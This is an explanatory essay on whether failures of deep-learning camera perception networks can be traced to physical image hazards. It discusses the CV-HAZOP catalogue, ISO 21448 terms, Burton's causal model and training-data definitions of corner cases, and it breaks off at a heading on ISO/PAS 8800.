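# Whether deep-learning perception failures can be traced to physical image causes

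## Camera perception, learned features and hazard catalogues

A perception network is a deep neural network (a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic) that turns camera images into labels, boxes or descriptions of a scene. Driver-assistance systems, drones and robots use such networks to find people, lanes and obstacles. Missing a pedestrian can kill someone, so engineers have to decide before release which images to test the network on. They can choose these images using a hazard catalogue, a systematic list of conditions that tend to make camera images hard to interpret, such as glare, fog, blur or one object hiding another. Engineers disagree about whether such a list can cover the failures of a network that learned its task from examples.

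### From the scene to the label

Suppose a pedestrian crosses a road at dusk in front of a car with a camera behind its windscreen. Light from the low sun and the street lamps travels through the air, where fog or rain may scatter part of it. Some of it strikes the pedestrian's coat, which absorbs certain wavelengths and reflects the rest in many directions. A parked van blocks a little of the reflected light. The light that reaches the camera passes through the windscreen and then the lens, which focuses it into a more or less sharp image on the sensor. Each sensor cell collects charge during the exposure, and the camera's electronics convert the charge into a number, adding a little random noise.

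The camera produces a grid of pixels. In an ordinary greyscale image, each pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three such numbers per pixel. The network receives only this grid from the camera. Each of its layers multiplies and adds numbers, and the last layer outputs, for example, a rectangle around a pedestrian, the label "person" and a score of 0.93.

Image content means everything present in the pixels, whether or not a person could name it. It includes a coat or fog, but also sensor noise and faint regularities that nobody would think to mention. The term "visual hazard" is narrower and means a nameable condition of light, medium, objects or camera that tends to make images harder to interpret.

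### Training and learned features

Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that no specification could cover pedestrians in all their variety. This is a large part of why carmakers want deep learning. Engineers collect a dataset of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) instead of writing rules for how a perception network recognises a pedestrian. Each xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its annotation, typically boxes that a person has drawn around the objects of interest.

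The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers it multiplies by. There are often millions of them. Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on some of the images and uses a formula, the loss function, to measure how far the outputs are from the annotations. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, shifts all the weights a little in the better direction, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

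In the usual mathematical description, the network learns to estimate p(Y = y | X = x), the probability of the annotation y given the image x. It learns this only from examples, so its estimate depends on the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of images in those examples. The network gives wrong results on images where its estimate is not good enough.

In normal use, a trained network is a fixed function of its input, because its weights do not change after training. If f is the network's arithmetic and w its weights, the output for an image x is f(x; w), so the same pixels give the same output. Exceptions include systems that keep learning in operation and a few that add randomness on purpose. A network that works on video is sure to repeat its output only for the same sequence of frames. Retraining produces a new w, which may change the output for the same x.

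The weights store learned features, which are patterns the network came to respond to through training. Suppose nearly all the pedestrians in a training set wear trousers. Two dark upright stripes that reach the ground side by side then coincide so regularly with the annotation "person" that training strengthens the weights that respond to them. No engineer chose this pattern, and perhaps none knows about it. It usually works well, but when somebody crosses the road in a floor-length coat, the stripes are missing and the network may overlook the person even though the light is good and the lens is in focus. Real learned features are seldom this easy to describe. Willers and colleagues call them, and their connection to the outputs, "rather counterintuitive and incomprehensible for us".

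ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for systems that can be dangerous even when no part has broken, has two terms for such a case. An insufficiency is a weakness inherent in the system that produces a wrong output only on certain inputs, here the trained network's reliance on the stripes. A triggering condition (called a "triggering event" in the 2019 pre-standard) is the input condition that makes the insufficiency produce a wrong output, here the long coat.

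Triggering conditions can also be ones that hazard catalogues list. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) altered photographs of cars in eight ways, including artificial frost, defocus blur and changed brightness. People can easily see the car in all eight examples, but ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, failed to recognise it in three.

### How experts built CV-HAZOP

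Nobody can test a network on every possible image. A greyscale picture of 640 by 480 pixels can take 256^(640 × 480) forms, which is about 10^739,811. Most of these are noise that no camera would produce, but the remainder is still far too large to test. For other kinds of software, testers handle this problem by sorting inputs into equivalence classes, whose members they treat as interchangeable, and testing one member of each class. Such classes are hard to define for images, because there is no obvious formula that picks out, for example, every picture that shows a tree.

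Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger of the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology proposed in *ERCIM News* that test images be grouped into classes by the difficulties they contain. All images with glare, for example, would form one class, represented by selected glare images. Their stated aim was to cover more situations with less test data. Engineers would test a self-driving car on "the right 100 km" instead of driving it a million kilometres.

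Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues borrowed a procedure from the chemical industry to find the difficulties, and published the resulting catalogue in *CV-HAZOP* in 2015. In a hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, experts break a system into parts, list the parameters that describe each part, and apply a fixed set of guide words to every parameter. In a chemical plant, for example, experts who apply "more" to "pressure" ask what an unexpectedly high pressure would mean and what would follow from it. The method works even for systems that the analysts know little about at the start. The group also valued the guide words as a source of inspiration that other risk analyses lack.

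A HAZOP needs a model of the system. A chemical plant has a pipe diagram, but computer vision in general has no equivalent, so Zendel and colleagues modelled the flow of information. In their model, the scene contains all the information a task requires. Light carries part of it to the camera, the camera converts the light into digital data, and the algorithm extracts an answer from the data. Each step can erase or distort some of the information. A hazard is any circumstance or relation that causes a loss of information, and analysts record it at the step where it first occurs. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, a doctoral dissertation on the project, explains that these hazards mostly reduce the quality of the data and so the system's performance, whereas a classical hazard can injure or kill.

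The model has seven parts, which the method calls locations:

- light sources
- the medium, usually air
- the single object, with properties such as texture and reflectance
- several objects together, where one may hide or mirror another
- the optics and mechanics of the camera
- the camera's electronics
- the algorithm

Each location has its own parameters. The medium has five: transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles. The analysts settled on 52 parameters across all seven locations. This number is a compromise, since too few parameters at a location leave gaps in the analysis, while too many take more effort and create duplicates.

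The group used 17 guide words. Seven are standard in every HAZOP ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than"). They adapted or added ten more for vision, five for deviations in space, such as "close / remote", and five for deviations in time, such as "faster / slower". Fifty-two parameters times 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. For each location, at least three members of the group worked through the combinations separately. They looked for a meaning in each one, considered its consequences and the hazard that could result, then compared and discussed their findings. The work involved nine experts and took a year.

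Some combinations had no sensible meaning, such as "close" or "remote" applied to the camera's electronics. Others had several meanings, so 884 combinations could produce 947 entries that the experts judged meaningful.

In one entry, for the location "light source", the experts applied the guide word "more" to the parameter "intensity", meaning that the source shines more strongly than expected. The consequence is too much light in the scene, and the hazard is that lit objects are overexposed. A sensor cell can hold only a limited charge, and once it is full, the pixel value stays at 255 however much more light arrives. The white side of a van in full sun and the pale grey lettering on it may both come out as 255, and then no later processing of that image can recover the lettering.

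"No" applied to the texture of an object means that the object has no texture and appears uniform. The hazard is that "no reliable correspondences can be found". That wording suits stereo vision, in which an algorithm matches points between the images of two cameras and computes distance from the shift between them. On a bare white wall, each point looks like its neighbours, so the algorithm has nothing to match, even if the light is perfect and the cameras are faultless.

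Test teams first define the task and the surroundings in which the system must work, then remove the entries in the generic list that do not apply. When six experts did this for stereo vision, they judged 552 of the 947 entries inapplicable and 289 relevant, and could not settle the remaining 106 from existing test data alone. The team then searches a test dataset for images that show the relevant hazards. The share of hazards it finds, say 70 per cent, measures the dataset's completeness, and each missing entry becomes an informal request for a new test image. Zendel and colleagues also checked whether stereo algorithms make errors more often where the hazards appear.

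In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) later wrote a checklist of hazards for stereo vision that specifies what an image must show to count as an example of a hazard. For strong light, a directly lit object must be overexposed while the rest of the image is correctly exposed. For missing texture, large parts of the image must be completely textureless. Fog is listed as "less" transparency of the medium. After the group removed duplicates and cases too extreme for indoor rooms and road scenes, 117 entries remained.

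The generic catalogue, by contrast, grew from 947 entries to 1,470 in the full list that Zendel cites in the dissertation. Part of the increase seems to come from how entries are counted. A 2015 entry could hold several consequences and hazards, while the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* often gives them separate rows, so that a light source only partly in view takes up four. Many rows merely refer to other rows, and a few contain only the word "MISSING". Because the method is so thorough, the list also includes some hazards that carmakers can ignore, such as the Doppler shift of a light source moving towards the camera.

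Some rows describe causes outside the image. Those under "algorithm" include wrong labels in the training data and training that stopped too early, after the system had learned only part of the relevant situations. Training also matters in one of the light-source rows, where a lamp in an unexpected position lowers an algorithm's detection rate "if it was trained using old scene data". Hu and colleagues needed a list of changes to single images, so they excluded all the "algorithm" rows, which don't change the image. They also dropped the rows on the number of cameras and on changes over time, and kept 954 of the 1,470 rows.

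Zendel and colleagues planned to extend the catalogue with lessons from tests and from systems in operation. One view is that such a list is enough even for neural networks, because every failure occurs on some image, and every image has content. The opposing view is that a list of image conditions leaves out part of the cause, because one network can fail on content that another handles correctly, depending on what each has learned.

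## The argument that every failure starts in the image

The argument for relying on a hazard catalogue starts from the fact that a trained network is a fixed function of its input. If the network finds a pedestrian in one image and misses the same pedestrian in another, a difference between the images must be responsible. Everything in an image got there along the physical route from light source to sensor, so that difference must have entered somewhere along the route. CV-HAZOP lists the hazards that experts identified at each stage of this route. If the experts were thorough, the list covers every failure, even one that involves a learned feature nobody knows about. Engineers could then test the network on an example of each hazard without needing to understand how the network works.

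This argument leaves room for odd learned features. An odd feature does no harm until some image sets it off, and engineers can photograph, sort and count images, which is more than they can do with features. But the argument runs together three claims that need different kinds of support:

- Every failure happens on some input image (the input claim).
- Engineers can name whatever in the image is responsible, using a finite list of physical conditions (the naming claim).
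- Images with the same named hazards give the same result, so one of them can stand for the rest in a test (the interchangeability claim).

The catalogue is enough for testing only if the naming claim and the interchangeability claim both hold. The input claim is true either way but doesn't help much.

### What follows from a fixed function

A failure is a wrong output, and the network computes each output from an image, so each failure has a corresponding image. This is true of any network, even a useless one. If someone sets all the weights to zero, the network gives the same output for every image and misses every pedestrian. The images it fails on need not contain glare, fog or blur, and may have nothing in common except that they show pedestrians, so the fault is in the weights.

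If a network with fixed weights gives different results for two pictures, the difference between the pictures must be the cause. But engineers can also keep the picture and retrain the network. If the new weights give the right answer, then by the same reasoning the old weights caused the failure. Safety engineers have models of failure that allow for both causes.

### Physical causes and useful names

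A respectable physical argument supports the naming claim. Zendel and colleagues based their model partly on the rendering equation, which graphics programs use to calculate the image a virtual camera would record of a scene. If a pixel changes, something in the scene, the light or the camera must have changed. So all image content, including sensor noise, has a physical cause.

However, a failure's physical cause may not have a useful name. Suppose a network overlooks a pedestrian in a floor-length coat because it learned to respond to trouser legs. An analyst could file the coat under the guide word "other than", which means a complete substitution, applied to the texture of an object. But a tram covered in advertising and a snowman would also fit that entry. The list therefore includes the coat only under an entry too broad to identify it, and a tester looking for an example of that entry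 may well choose the tram.

It can also be hard to infer the physical cause from the image. Zendel and four co-authors had this problem in 2018 when they built WildDash, a set of road images chosen for the hazards they contain. A picture could be blurred by motion or by an out-of-focus lens, and it is often impossible to tell which from the picture alone. The team therefore grouped hazards into ten clusters by their visible effect. One cluster, "variations", includes uncommon versions of familiar objects. The long coat would fit there, but for a network, what counts as uncommon depends on the training images, so "variations" doesn't describe a purely physical condition.

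The same difficulty affects a few of the physical rows in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*. If a light source emits only part of the expected spectrum, the listed risk is that the algorithm misses objects because the surroundings differ from the "expected/trained one". A row about patterned light also mentions training. Guide words such as "more" and "less" describe a departure from what somebody expects. The designers of a chemical plant can look up the intended pressure, but a network that learned from examples has no written specification of the intended coat length.

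### When one image can stand for many

The interchangeability claim is the most demanding of the three, and it helps to write it out. Let X be the set of images that the camera can deliver in use, and let θ stand for the weights (called w above). The network's output for an image x is f(x; θ), and its failure set is

F(θ) = {x in X : f(x; θ) is wrong}.

Suppose the catalogue lists k hazards. The hazard profile h(x) is a row of k digits, with a 1 for each hazard that is present in x and a 0 for each that is absent. One test image per profile is enough to find all the profiles on which the network fails, and to clear all the others, only if the following holds for every pair of images x and x′ in X:

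if h(x) = h(x′), then x and x′ are both in F(θ) or both outside it.

Every group of images with the same profile must therefore contain only failures or only successes. Software testers call such a group homogeneous. When a group is mixed, a pass on one image doesn't show that the others would pass.

For fog, the condition holds only if a given network gets every foggy image right or every one wrong. A single foggy image would then be enough to test that network. Different networks can still disagree, with one failing on every foggy image and another on none.

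An invented example shows how this can happen. The catalogue lists two hazards, fog and glare. Network A has learned to respond to the two dark stripes of a pair of trousers, and network B to the narrow neck between head and shoulders. All four images show one pedestrian.

| Image | Pedestrian | Profile (fog, glare) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | trousers, bare head | (0, 0) | finds | finds |
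| 2 | floor-length coat, bare head | (0, 0) | misses | finds |
| 3 | trousers, hood up | (1, 0) | finds | misses |
| 4 | floor-length coat, bare head | (1, 0) | misses | finds |

A badly chosen representative image can hide a failure or lead a tester to blame the wrong hazard. A tester who picks images 1 and 3 to represent the two profiles will pass network A, which misses half of the pedestrians. Network B can't handle the hood, but it copes with the fog in image 4. In the two chosen images, though, it succeeds in clear air and fails in fog, so fog looks like the problem.

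Engineers could add "hidden legs" and "hidden neck" to the catalogue, but only after discovering what the networks had learned. All four images would then have different profiles, and the condition would hold for this small set, but network C might depend on something else. No catalogue written in advance can satisfy the condition for every possible network unless it gives every image its own profile. Whenever two different images share a profile, a large enough network can have weights that give the right answer on one and the wrong answer on the other. Ordinary training does not produce every possible set of weights, so experiments are needed to measure how often it produces networks that are right on one image and wrong on another with the same profile.

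There is a trade-off between the two claims. Broad names can easily cover everything, but the images under each name then have little in common. Narrower names make the images in a class more alike but lengthen the list. A list of 117 hazards, the length of the group's stereo checklist, already allows 2^117 profiles, or about 1.7 × 10^35, far too many to test. If all possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels were spread over these profiles, each profile would still hold about 10^739,776 images on average. Even with the noise images excluded, the argument relies heavily on the claim that one image can stand for its class.

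In practice, users of the catalogue let one case stand for several. Hu and colleagues started with 50 image alterations from two software collections and judged that 45 of them matched hazards in the catalogue. Of these, 31 could vary smoothly in strength. Several could correspond to the same catalogue entry, so the team used one alteration per entry, which left eight. Brightening can make a car easier to see in a dark photograph but harder to see in a pale one, so the team did not rely on an alteration's name alone. They sorted the altered images by how much the visible quality had changed and judged each network on its accuracy over many images, which means a network can meet the requirement and still fail on particular images.

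A defender of the catalogue could give up strict homogeneity and claim only that a hazard raises the failure rate within its class, which testers then estimate from a sample. This is far more plausible, but testers can no longer rely on a few images per class, which was the attraction of equivalence classes. If a network fails on 5 per cent of foggy images, testers need 59 random foggy images for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, they need 2,995. The sample must also resemble the foggy scenes that cars will meet on the road, with the same mixture of coats and hoods.

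### How much Zendel and colleagues claim

Zendel and colleagues, who compiled the catalogue, never claim that hazards in the image are sufficient to explain every failure. That claim is an interpretation of their programme, though their first paper gives it some support. There they set out to create "an exhaustive checklist" of visual hazards with two uses. Testers could make their datasets complete by including all the relevant hazards, and they could reduce redundancy by leaving out data that contained only hazards they had already identified. The second use assumes that images with the same hazard are interchangeable, because another foggy picture is redundant only if it would give the same result as the first. However, they also write in that paper that the list is "not considered final".

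Their later work is more cautious. The 2017 stereo paper in Zendel's dissertation tells analysts to look for at least one example of each hazard, preferably in an image that shows no other, and calls the result a rough estimate of the risks covered. It adds that representative statistics need more than one data point per hazard, and recommends series of images in which a hazard gradually gets worse. This amounts to giving up the strict interchangeability claim. In the dissertation's introduction, Zendel writes that test data can never completely match the open world, so "no definitive dataset exists".

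The WildDash paper comes closest to claiming that failures can be traced to physical causes. Zendel and co-authors concede that it can be difficult to find out why a machine-learning system went wrong, but they expect well-labelled test images to help. They propose that if a statistically significant number of tests with a certain hazard fail, one can assume that the system is not robust against that hazard. This is a sensible working rule, but if the hazard tends to occur together with something else, the failures may have another source. People put their hoods up in bad weather, so network B might do badly in a large collection of foggy street scenes even if fog had no effect on it. The rule also does not imply that a system that passes the tests is safe in fog.

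### The place where the loss first occurs

Every hazard eventually shows up in the algorithm's output, so Zendel and colleagues record each one at the location "where it first occurred". They offer this rule as an effective way to compile hazards, not as a theory of what causes individual failures. But anyone who wants to trace failures with the catalogue needs such a rule, and theirs is awkward for the view that physical hazards are enough to explain failures.

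The rule of assigning a failure to the first loss of information can only sort failures if it counts decisive losses, meaning those that leave too little in the image to work out the right answer. In the catalogue's own model, every photograph loses some information before it reaches the algorithm. If any loss counted, every wrong label would be assigned to an earlier stage, and none to the algorithm's interpretation of the image. For example, Hu and colleagues altered three photographs of a car by changing the contrast in one, adding defocus blur to another and adding random noise to the third. ResNet50 failed to recognise the car in all three, although people easily could. Defocus removes fine detail at the lens, so if any loss counted, the rule would assign the failure on the blurred photograph to the optics, even though people could still recognise the car.

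People could still see the car in the blurred photograph, so no decisive loss had occurred before the pixels reached the network. Under the rule, this failure therefore belongs to the algorithm, as does the failure with the pedestrian in the long coat. The catalogue's definition of information supports this conclusion. Zendel and colleagues use the word for data "which has been assigned a meaning", rather than in its strict mathematical sense. In the picture of the coat, all the data reaches the network, but the network fails to assign it the meaning "person".

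Hu and colleagues set a formal standard based on human performance. If a change to an image does not affect people's decision, it should not affect the network's either. They collected answers from about 2,000 people to find out how much change people tolerate. For frost on pictures of cars, they set the limit for preserving accuracy at 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means no visible loss of quality. Engineers can use such limits to judge, at least for typical images, whether a hazard is merely present or has removed the information needed to answer. An image that people can read contains enough information, but one they can't read may still contain a pattern that a network can detect and human eyes can't.

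### What the "algorithm" rows contain

The catalogue does include failures that begin after the image. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, 193 of the 1,470 rows, about 13 per cent, come under "algorithm". Many concern ordinary software and operating trouble: 20 rows cover parameters, such as a threshold set too high, 37 the history of earlier frames, 38 calibration, 17 real-time performance, and 29 the runtime environment, including corrupted memory. The remaining 52 come under "models", which is where training appears.

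Some of these rows cover problems other than wrong labels and training that ended too soon. In one, a trained model doesn't cover enough variants of a task. In another, the training data are the opposite of what occurs in use, so the system learns good cases as bad ones. In a third, a system keeps learning in operation and eventually treats critical situations as normal because they happen so often. In a fourth, a model learns a single event as typical and then misclassifies the general cases.

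None of the rows names a learned feature. The closest is probably the row in which the algorithm "expects special configuration of object" and therefore misses objects. That would describe a network that responds only to people with two visible legs, but the row is listed under periodic changes over time and seems to be meant for something else. The row about too few variants also fits the coat, but it would fit almost any trained network, because no training set includes every variant. To make it useful, engineers would have to find out which variants this network can't handle.

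Testers also have to use these rows differently. They can work out what to photograph from an entry for fog, but for "Trained model is not covering enough variants" they have to examine the training set or the network. The full catalogue therefore does include failures that can originate in training, but the part used to generate test images cannot supply the missing detail.

The WildDash paper, by the team that compiled the catalogue, explains one failure partly by what a network had learned. Zendel and colleagues turned a street scene upside down and gave it to a network that labels every pixel. At the top of the picture, where the road now was, the network produced a mixture of "road" and "sky". The paper attributes this partly to "implicitly learned location priors", meaning that training had tied the labels to the usual positions of things. "Upside down" is a good physical description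 of the input, but it doesn't explain why the labels conflicted there, or why a network trained on inverted streets might do better.

### Replies in defence of the catalogue

Defenders can point out that a physical description holds for any algorithm. Engineers can write it before the network exists and keep it when they retrain. Hu and colleagues treat the network as a black box so that others can reuse their requirements for new models. There is also some evidence that different algorithms have difficulty with the same images. The 2017 stereo paper in Zendel's dissertation concludes that the marked images are difficult regardless of dataset or algorithm. However, most of the algorithms in that comparison were hand-designed rather than learned, and the paper also reports that they behaved quite differently on the same data.

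The defenders are right about cases like the overexposed lettering on the white van. If two vans with different lettering produce the same white pixels, any fixed network must give the same output for both, so any reading it gives will be wrong for at least one of them. Retraining cannot change this. At best, it could teach the network to report that the lettering is unreadable. When the information is completely lost, the physical hazard explains the failure without reference to learned features. But glare, fog and blur often leave part of the information in the image, and then the result depends on whether the network can use what remains.

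Another reply is that testers have to work with what they can control. They can order two hundred pictures of fog or wait for a low sun, but they can't order pictures that trigger a feature nobody has discovered. When a new kind of failure turns up, the procedure lets them add a specialised entry to the list, so the long coat becomes a test case for every later network. These are good reasons to begin with the hazards and keep the catalogue up to date, but they don't show that a network which passes has no undiscovered failures. Network A could pass a test with fog and clear air and still miss a pedestrian in a long coat.

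## How safety engineering splits the cause between image and network

Network A fails to detect the pedestrian in the long coat because of both the coat and what the network learned about trouser legs. The failure would not occur if either cause were absent. Safety engineers who work on trained networks include both causes in their models of failure, and the international standards body ISO has since adopted similar wording. A recent proposal goes further and defines difficult images only in terms of the training data.

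### From training data to an unsafe action

Safety analysts commonly trace a system's failure back to an erroneous state inside it, and from there to the fault that caused that state. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adapts this scheme to trained networks. Applied to the coat, the chain has six steps:

1. The training data or the architecture has a limitation. Here, nearly all the pedestrians in the dataset wear trousers.
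2. The limitation causes an insufficiency in the trained network, which comes to rely on two dark stripes.
3. An input triggers the insufficiency. A person in a floor-length coat steps into view.
4. The network produces an erroneous output, with no box around the person.
5. The post-processing, meaning the software that checks and corrects the network's output, fails to compensate. It might have compared the camera's result with radar.
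6. The system takes an unsafe action, and the car drives on.

The image enters at the third step, by which time the dataset and the weights may have been unchanged for months. The last two steps depend on more than the image or the network alone, because a good radar check can make the same wrong output harmless.

Burton also gives a sample analysis of a pedestrian detector. Its causes column includes an incomplete specification of the task, accidental correlations in the training data, and a shift between training and operational data, but no light or weather conditions. In this scheme, fog can trigger an error, but the causes column lists only what made the network vulnerable to fog.

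*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), on highly automated driving (HAD), attributes a perception error to an insufficiency in the network combined with triggering data. The error may or may not lead to a failure of the whole vehicle, such as needless braking. Sämann and colleagues divide the reasons for insufficiencies into inherited ones, which come with the basic principles of current networks, and acquired ones, which come from choices about data, architecture and training. They accept the inherited reasons as given and try to reduce the acquired ones.

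One example is occlusion, which every hazard catalogue lists. Experts can draw a heat map of the image areas that most influenced a network's output, and may find that the network relies on only part of the pedestrian. The network may then miss people when something covers that part. If it relies on the legs, a low wall is enough to trigger the error, whereas a network that relies on the head has more trouble with an umbrella. "Occlusion" describes both images correctly, but engineers can't tell from the word which image is dangerous for which network.

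Sämann and colleagues list five kinds of insufficiency, and not all of them fit the chain. One is a lack of explainability, which a network has on every image, so no particular image triggers it. The model of a joint cause works best for poor generalisation and poor robustness, where the network does well on some inputs and badly on others.

### Where the two halves enter the failure rate

Burton also writes the requirement for safety as a formula. Let I be the set of possible inputs, and let M(i) be the output of the machine-learning system, including its post-processing, for input i. A(i) means that the input meets the assumptions under which the system must work, for example that the car is on a public road and the camera is switched on. G(i, M(i)) means that the output meets the guarantee, for example that a box covers each nearby pedestrian closely enough. The system is safe if

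for every i in I: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds.

Nobody can check this for every input, so Burton replaces it with an acceptance criterion of the kind that ISO 21448 asks for. If P(i) is the probability of meeting input i in operation, the requirement becomes

(sum of P(i) where A and G both hold) / (sum of P(i) where A holds) ≥ AC,

where AC is the lowest acceptable probability of a correct result. The image enters through i and through P, which describes how often each kind of image occurs. The network enters through M.

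An example with invented numbers illustrates how the cause is split between image and network. Suppose a network misses 90 per cent of pedestrians in long coats and 1 per cent of all others. Retraining lowers the first rate to 5 per cent and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose also that 2 per cent of pedestrians wear long coats in summer and 20 per cent in winter.

| | Missed in summer | Missed in winter |
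|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| After retraining | 1.1% | 1.8% |

Winter adds 16 percentage points to the old network's failure rate but less than one point to the new network's. An engineer cannot divide the 18.8 per cent into a share due to coats and a share due to the network, because the effect of the coats depends on the network. At best, the engineer can report what happens to the failure rate when only one of the two changes.

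In practice, P is unknown. Burton writes that nobody can ever characterise it perfectly for something as complex as automated driving, and proposes a measured failure rate as a stand-in:

λ = (tested inputs where A holds and G fails) / (tested inputs where A holds),

with the requirement that 1 − λ be greater than AC. This formula gives every tested input the same weight, so the result depends heavily on how testers chose the images. If they fill half the test set with long coats, the old network in the example fails on 45.5 per cent of it. That is a good way to discover the weakness and a poor way to estimate the risk on the road. Burton therefore asks for test inputs that reflect the expected distribution, and for separate, targeted tests of the network's insufficiencies. A pass rate on its own will usually be too weak, in his view, because failures of trained networks are not spread evenly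 over the inputs.

### A layer for what the network lacks

Researchers on automated driving often speak of corner cases, meaning situations that are rare, critical or both. Many sort them into layers that resemble the locations in CV-HAZOP. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), which offers a machine-readable vocabulary for corner cases, gives camera examples for three layers. The sensor layer includes dead pixels and dirt on the lens, the content layer includes an animal on the road or people pictured on a billboard, and the temporal layer includes a car accident, which unfolds over several images.

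*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) added a "method layer" for corner cases that arise from uncertainty in the method itself or in the distribution of the data. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this layer from the first three by how its cases are found. Experts can describe the first three layers by thinking about roads and cameras, whereas method-layer cases appear when a trained model reaches its limits, for instance because its training data was incomplete.

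Some failures fit both the content layer and the method layer. Bogdoll and colleagues file a pedestrian in a costume under "object level", which is part of the content layer, but they describe the group it belongs to as objects that were "never or only to a small extent included in the training data". A costumed pedestrian is therefore a content-layer case only for networks that have seen few costumes. The long coat is likewise both an unfamiliar object in the content layer and a gap in the network's knowledge in the method layer. Analysts who must pick one layer will pick differently. They could avoid the choice by recording both the condition in the scene and the gap in the network for each failure, which would be consistent with Burton's chain.

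*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists seven factors that make a perception result uncertain and describes how some of them affect others, which allows image and network causes to overlap. Distance, occlusion and poor light belong to the scene, and resolution and noise to the sensor. What the model learned is a separate factor, which depends partly on how well the training scenes covered the task. Another factor is the mismatch between training and operation. One example in the paper is a car whose sensor is calibrated differently from the one that recorded the training data. A camera like this can produce a sharp, well-lit image that looks fine to a person. The difficulty arises because the image differs from the training images, so it can't be attributed to the image or the network alone.

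### Corner cases defined by the training data

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, make this difference the whole definition. Let x be a new image, y its correct label, and P the distribution of images and labels in the training data. The new observation is a corner case if and only if

P(x, y) ≈ 0.

Corner cases can be semantic or co-variate. In a semantic corner case, an unfamiliar object appears in one part of an otherwise familiar image. In a co-variate corner case, the whole image changes while the objects stay familiar, as when fog covers an ordinary street.

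A condition can therefore stop being a corner case without any physical change, as Schmidt and colleagues conclude for weather. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 pictures, all taken in clear air. Fog has probability zero in this set, so a foggy street is a corner case. If the developers add 500 foggy pictures, fog makes up 4.8 per cent of the data and is no longer a corner case for a network trained on the new set. The droplets scatter light as before, and the CV-HAZOP entry for reduced transparency of the medium still applies. A combination of familiar conditions can remain a corner case, however. If all the long coats in the data appear in clear weather, a long coat in fog still has a probability near zero.

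Their other example is the traffic jam, which an earlier scheme defines as an anomaly. Yet the BMW and Daimler systems that drive without constant driver supervision operate only in traffic jams. For a network trained on images of these jams, dense traffic is normal and an empty motorway could be the anomaly. The example relies on the unstated assumption that the developers trained on jams. One would expect them to, but a product's training data need not match the conditions in which it operates.

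### Rare images, common images and unreadable ones

The formula can't be used as written, because the empirical distribution of a training set gives each of its N images a probability of 1/N and every other image a probability of zero. A second photograph of the same street, taken a moment later with different sensor noise, would then be a corner case. To avoid this, one needs a measure of similarity between images and has to use it to estimate how densely the training images surround a new one.

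Schmidt and colleagues pass the training images through the first part of U3HS, a trained network that labels every pixel, and average the activity of each internal channel over the image. This gives a short row of numbers for each image. One method then fits a mixture of bell curves to these rows, and another measures the distance from a new image to its 50th-nearest training image. A network with different weights would produce different rows and could rank the same images differently. The team therefore measures how unusual an image is as judged by one particular network's internal activity, although the definition mentions only the data.

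They trained U3HS and a second network, Prior2Former, on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes without bad weather. They then tested both on Cityscapes pictures with artificial fog of three densities, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres by the usual formula. The second column of the table gives the chance that a random foggy picture scores as more unusual than a random clear one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy is the average overlap between predicted and correct regions, with a maximum of 100.

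| Visibility | Foggy picture scores as more unusual | Accuracy of Prior2Former | Accuracy of U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 67.8% | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| 300 m | 87.2% | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| 150 m | 98.5% | 68.5 | 51.9 |

Schmidt and colleagues take these results as support for their definition, because thin fog barely stands out from the training data and reduces accuracy only slightly. But thicker fog both makes a picture more unusual and removes more of the information in it, so either could explain the loss of accuracy. Three fog densities are too few to settle the matter. A comparison with networks trained on fog would separate the two explanations.

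Unusual images do not always cause failures. At 150 metres, when fog is easy to tell from the training data, Prior2Former still scores 68.5, well above U3HS's score in the thinnest fog. The networks differ by about 17 points in thin fog, while going from thin to thick fog lowers each network's score by about 7. Much of the gap between the networks probably has nothing to do with fog, but it means that the training set alone doesn't determine the result.

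The team also added fog to photographs of roads with unexpected obstacles, and the two networks reacted differently. With each network set to catch 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels, the share of other pixels that U3HS wrongly flagged rose from 26.1 per cent in clear air to 45.4 per cent in the thinnest fog. For Prior2Former, it fell slightly, from 16.8 to 16.0 per cent. The fog was the same for both networks, and neither had trained on it. The test is small, but its result fits Burton's chain better than it fits a definition based on data alone, because the chain names both the architecture and the data as possible sources of insufficiencies.

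A score for unusualness can also react to differences that hardly matter. The mixture method separated Audi's A2D2 pictures from Cityscapes with a score of 99.9 per cent, higher than for the thickest fog, though Schmidt and colleagues chose A2D2 to represent a minor change of surroundings. A different camera alone may produce such a score. An engineer who treated every high unusualness score as a likely failure would raise many false alarms.

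Networks can also fail on common images. A network that stopped training too early, or is too small for its task, may do badly even on ordinary streets in the dataset. Burton notes that a model can underfit some parts of its operating domain and overfit others. Fog that hides a pedestrian completely removes the information from the image, as overexposure did with the lettering on the van. Adding a thousand such pictures to the training set would make the situation common but wouldn't make the pedestrian visible, so a definition that considers only rarity would miss this failure.

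### The wording of ISO/PAS 8800

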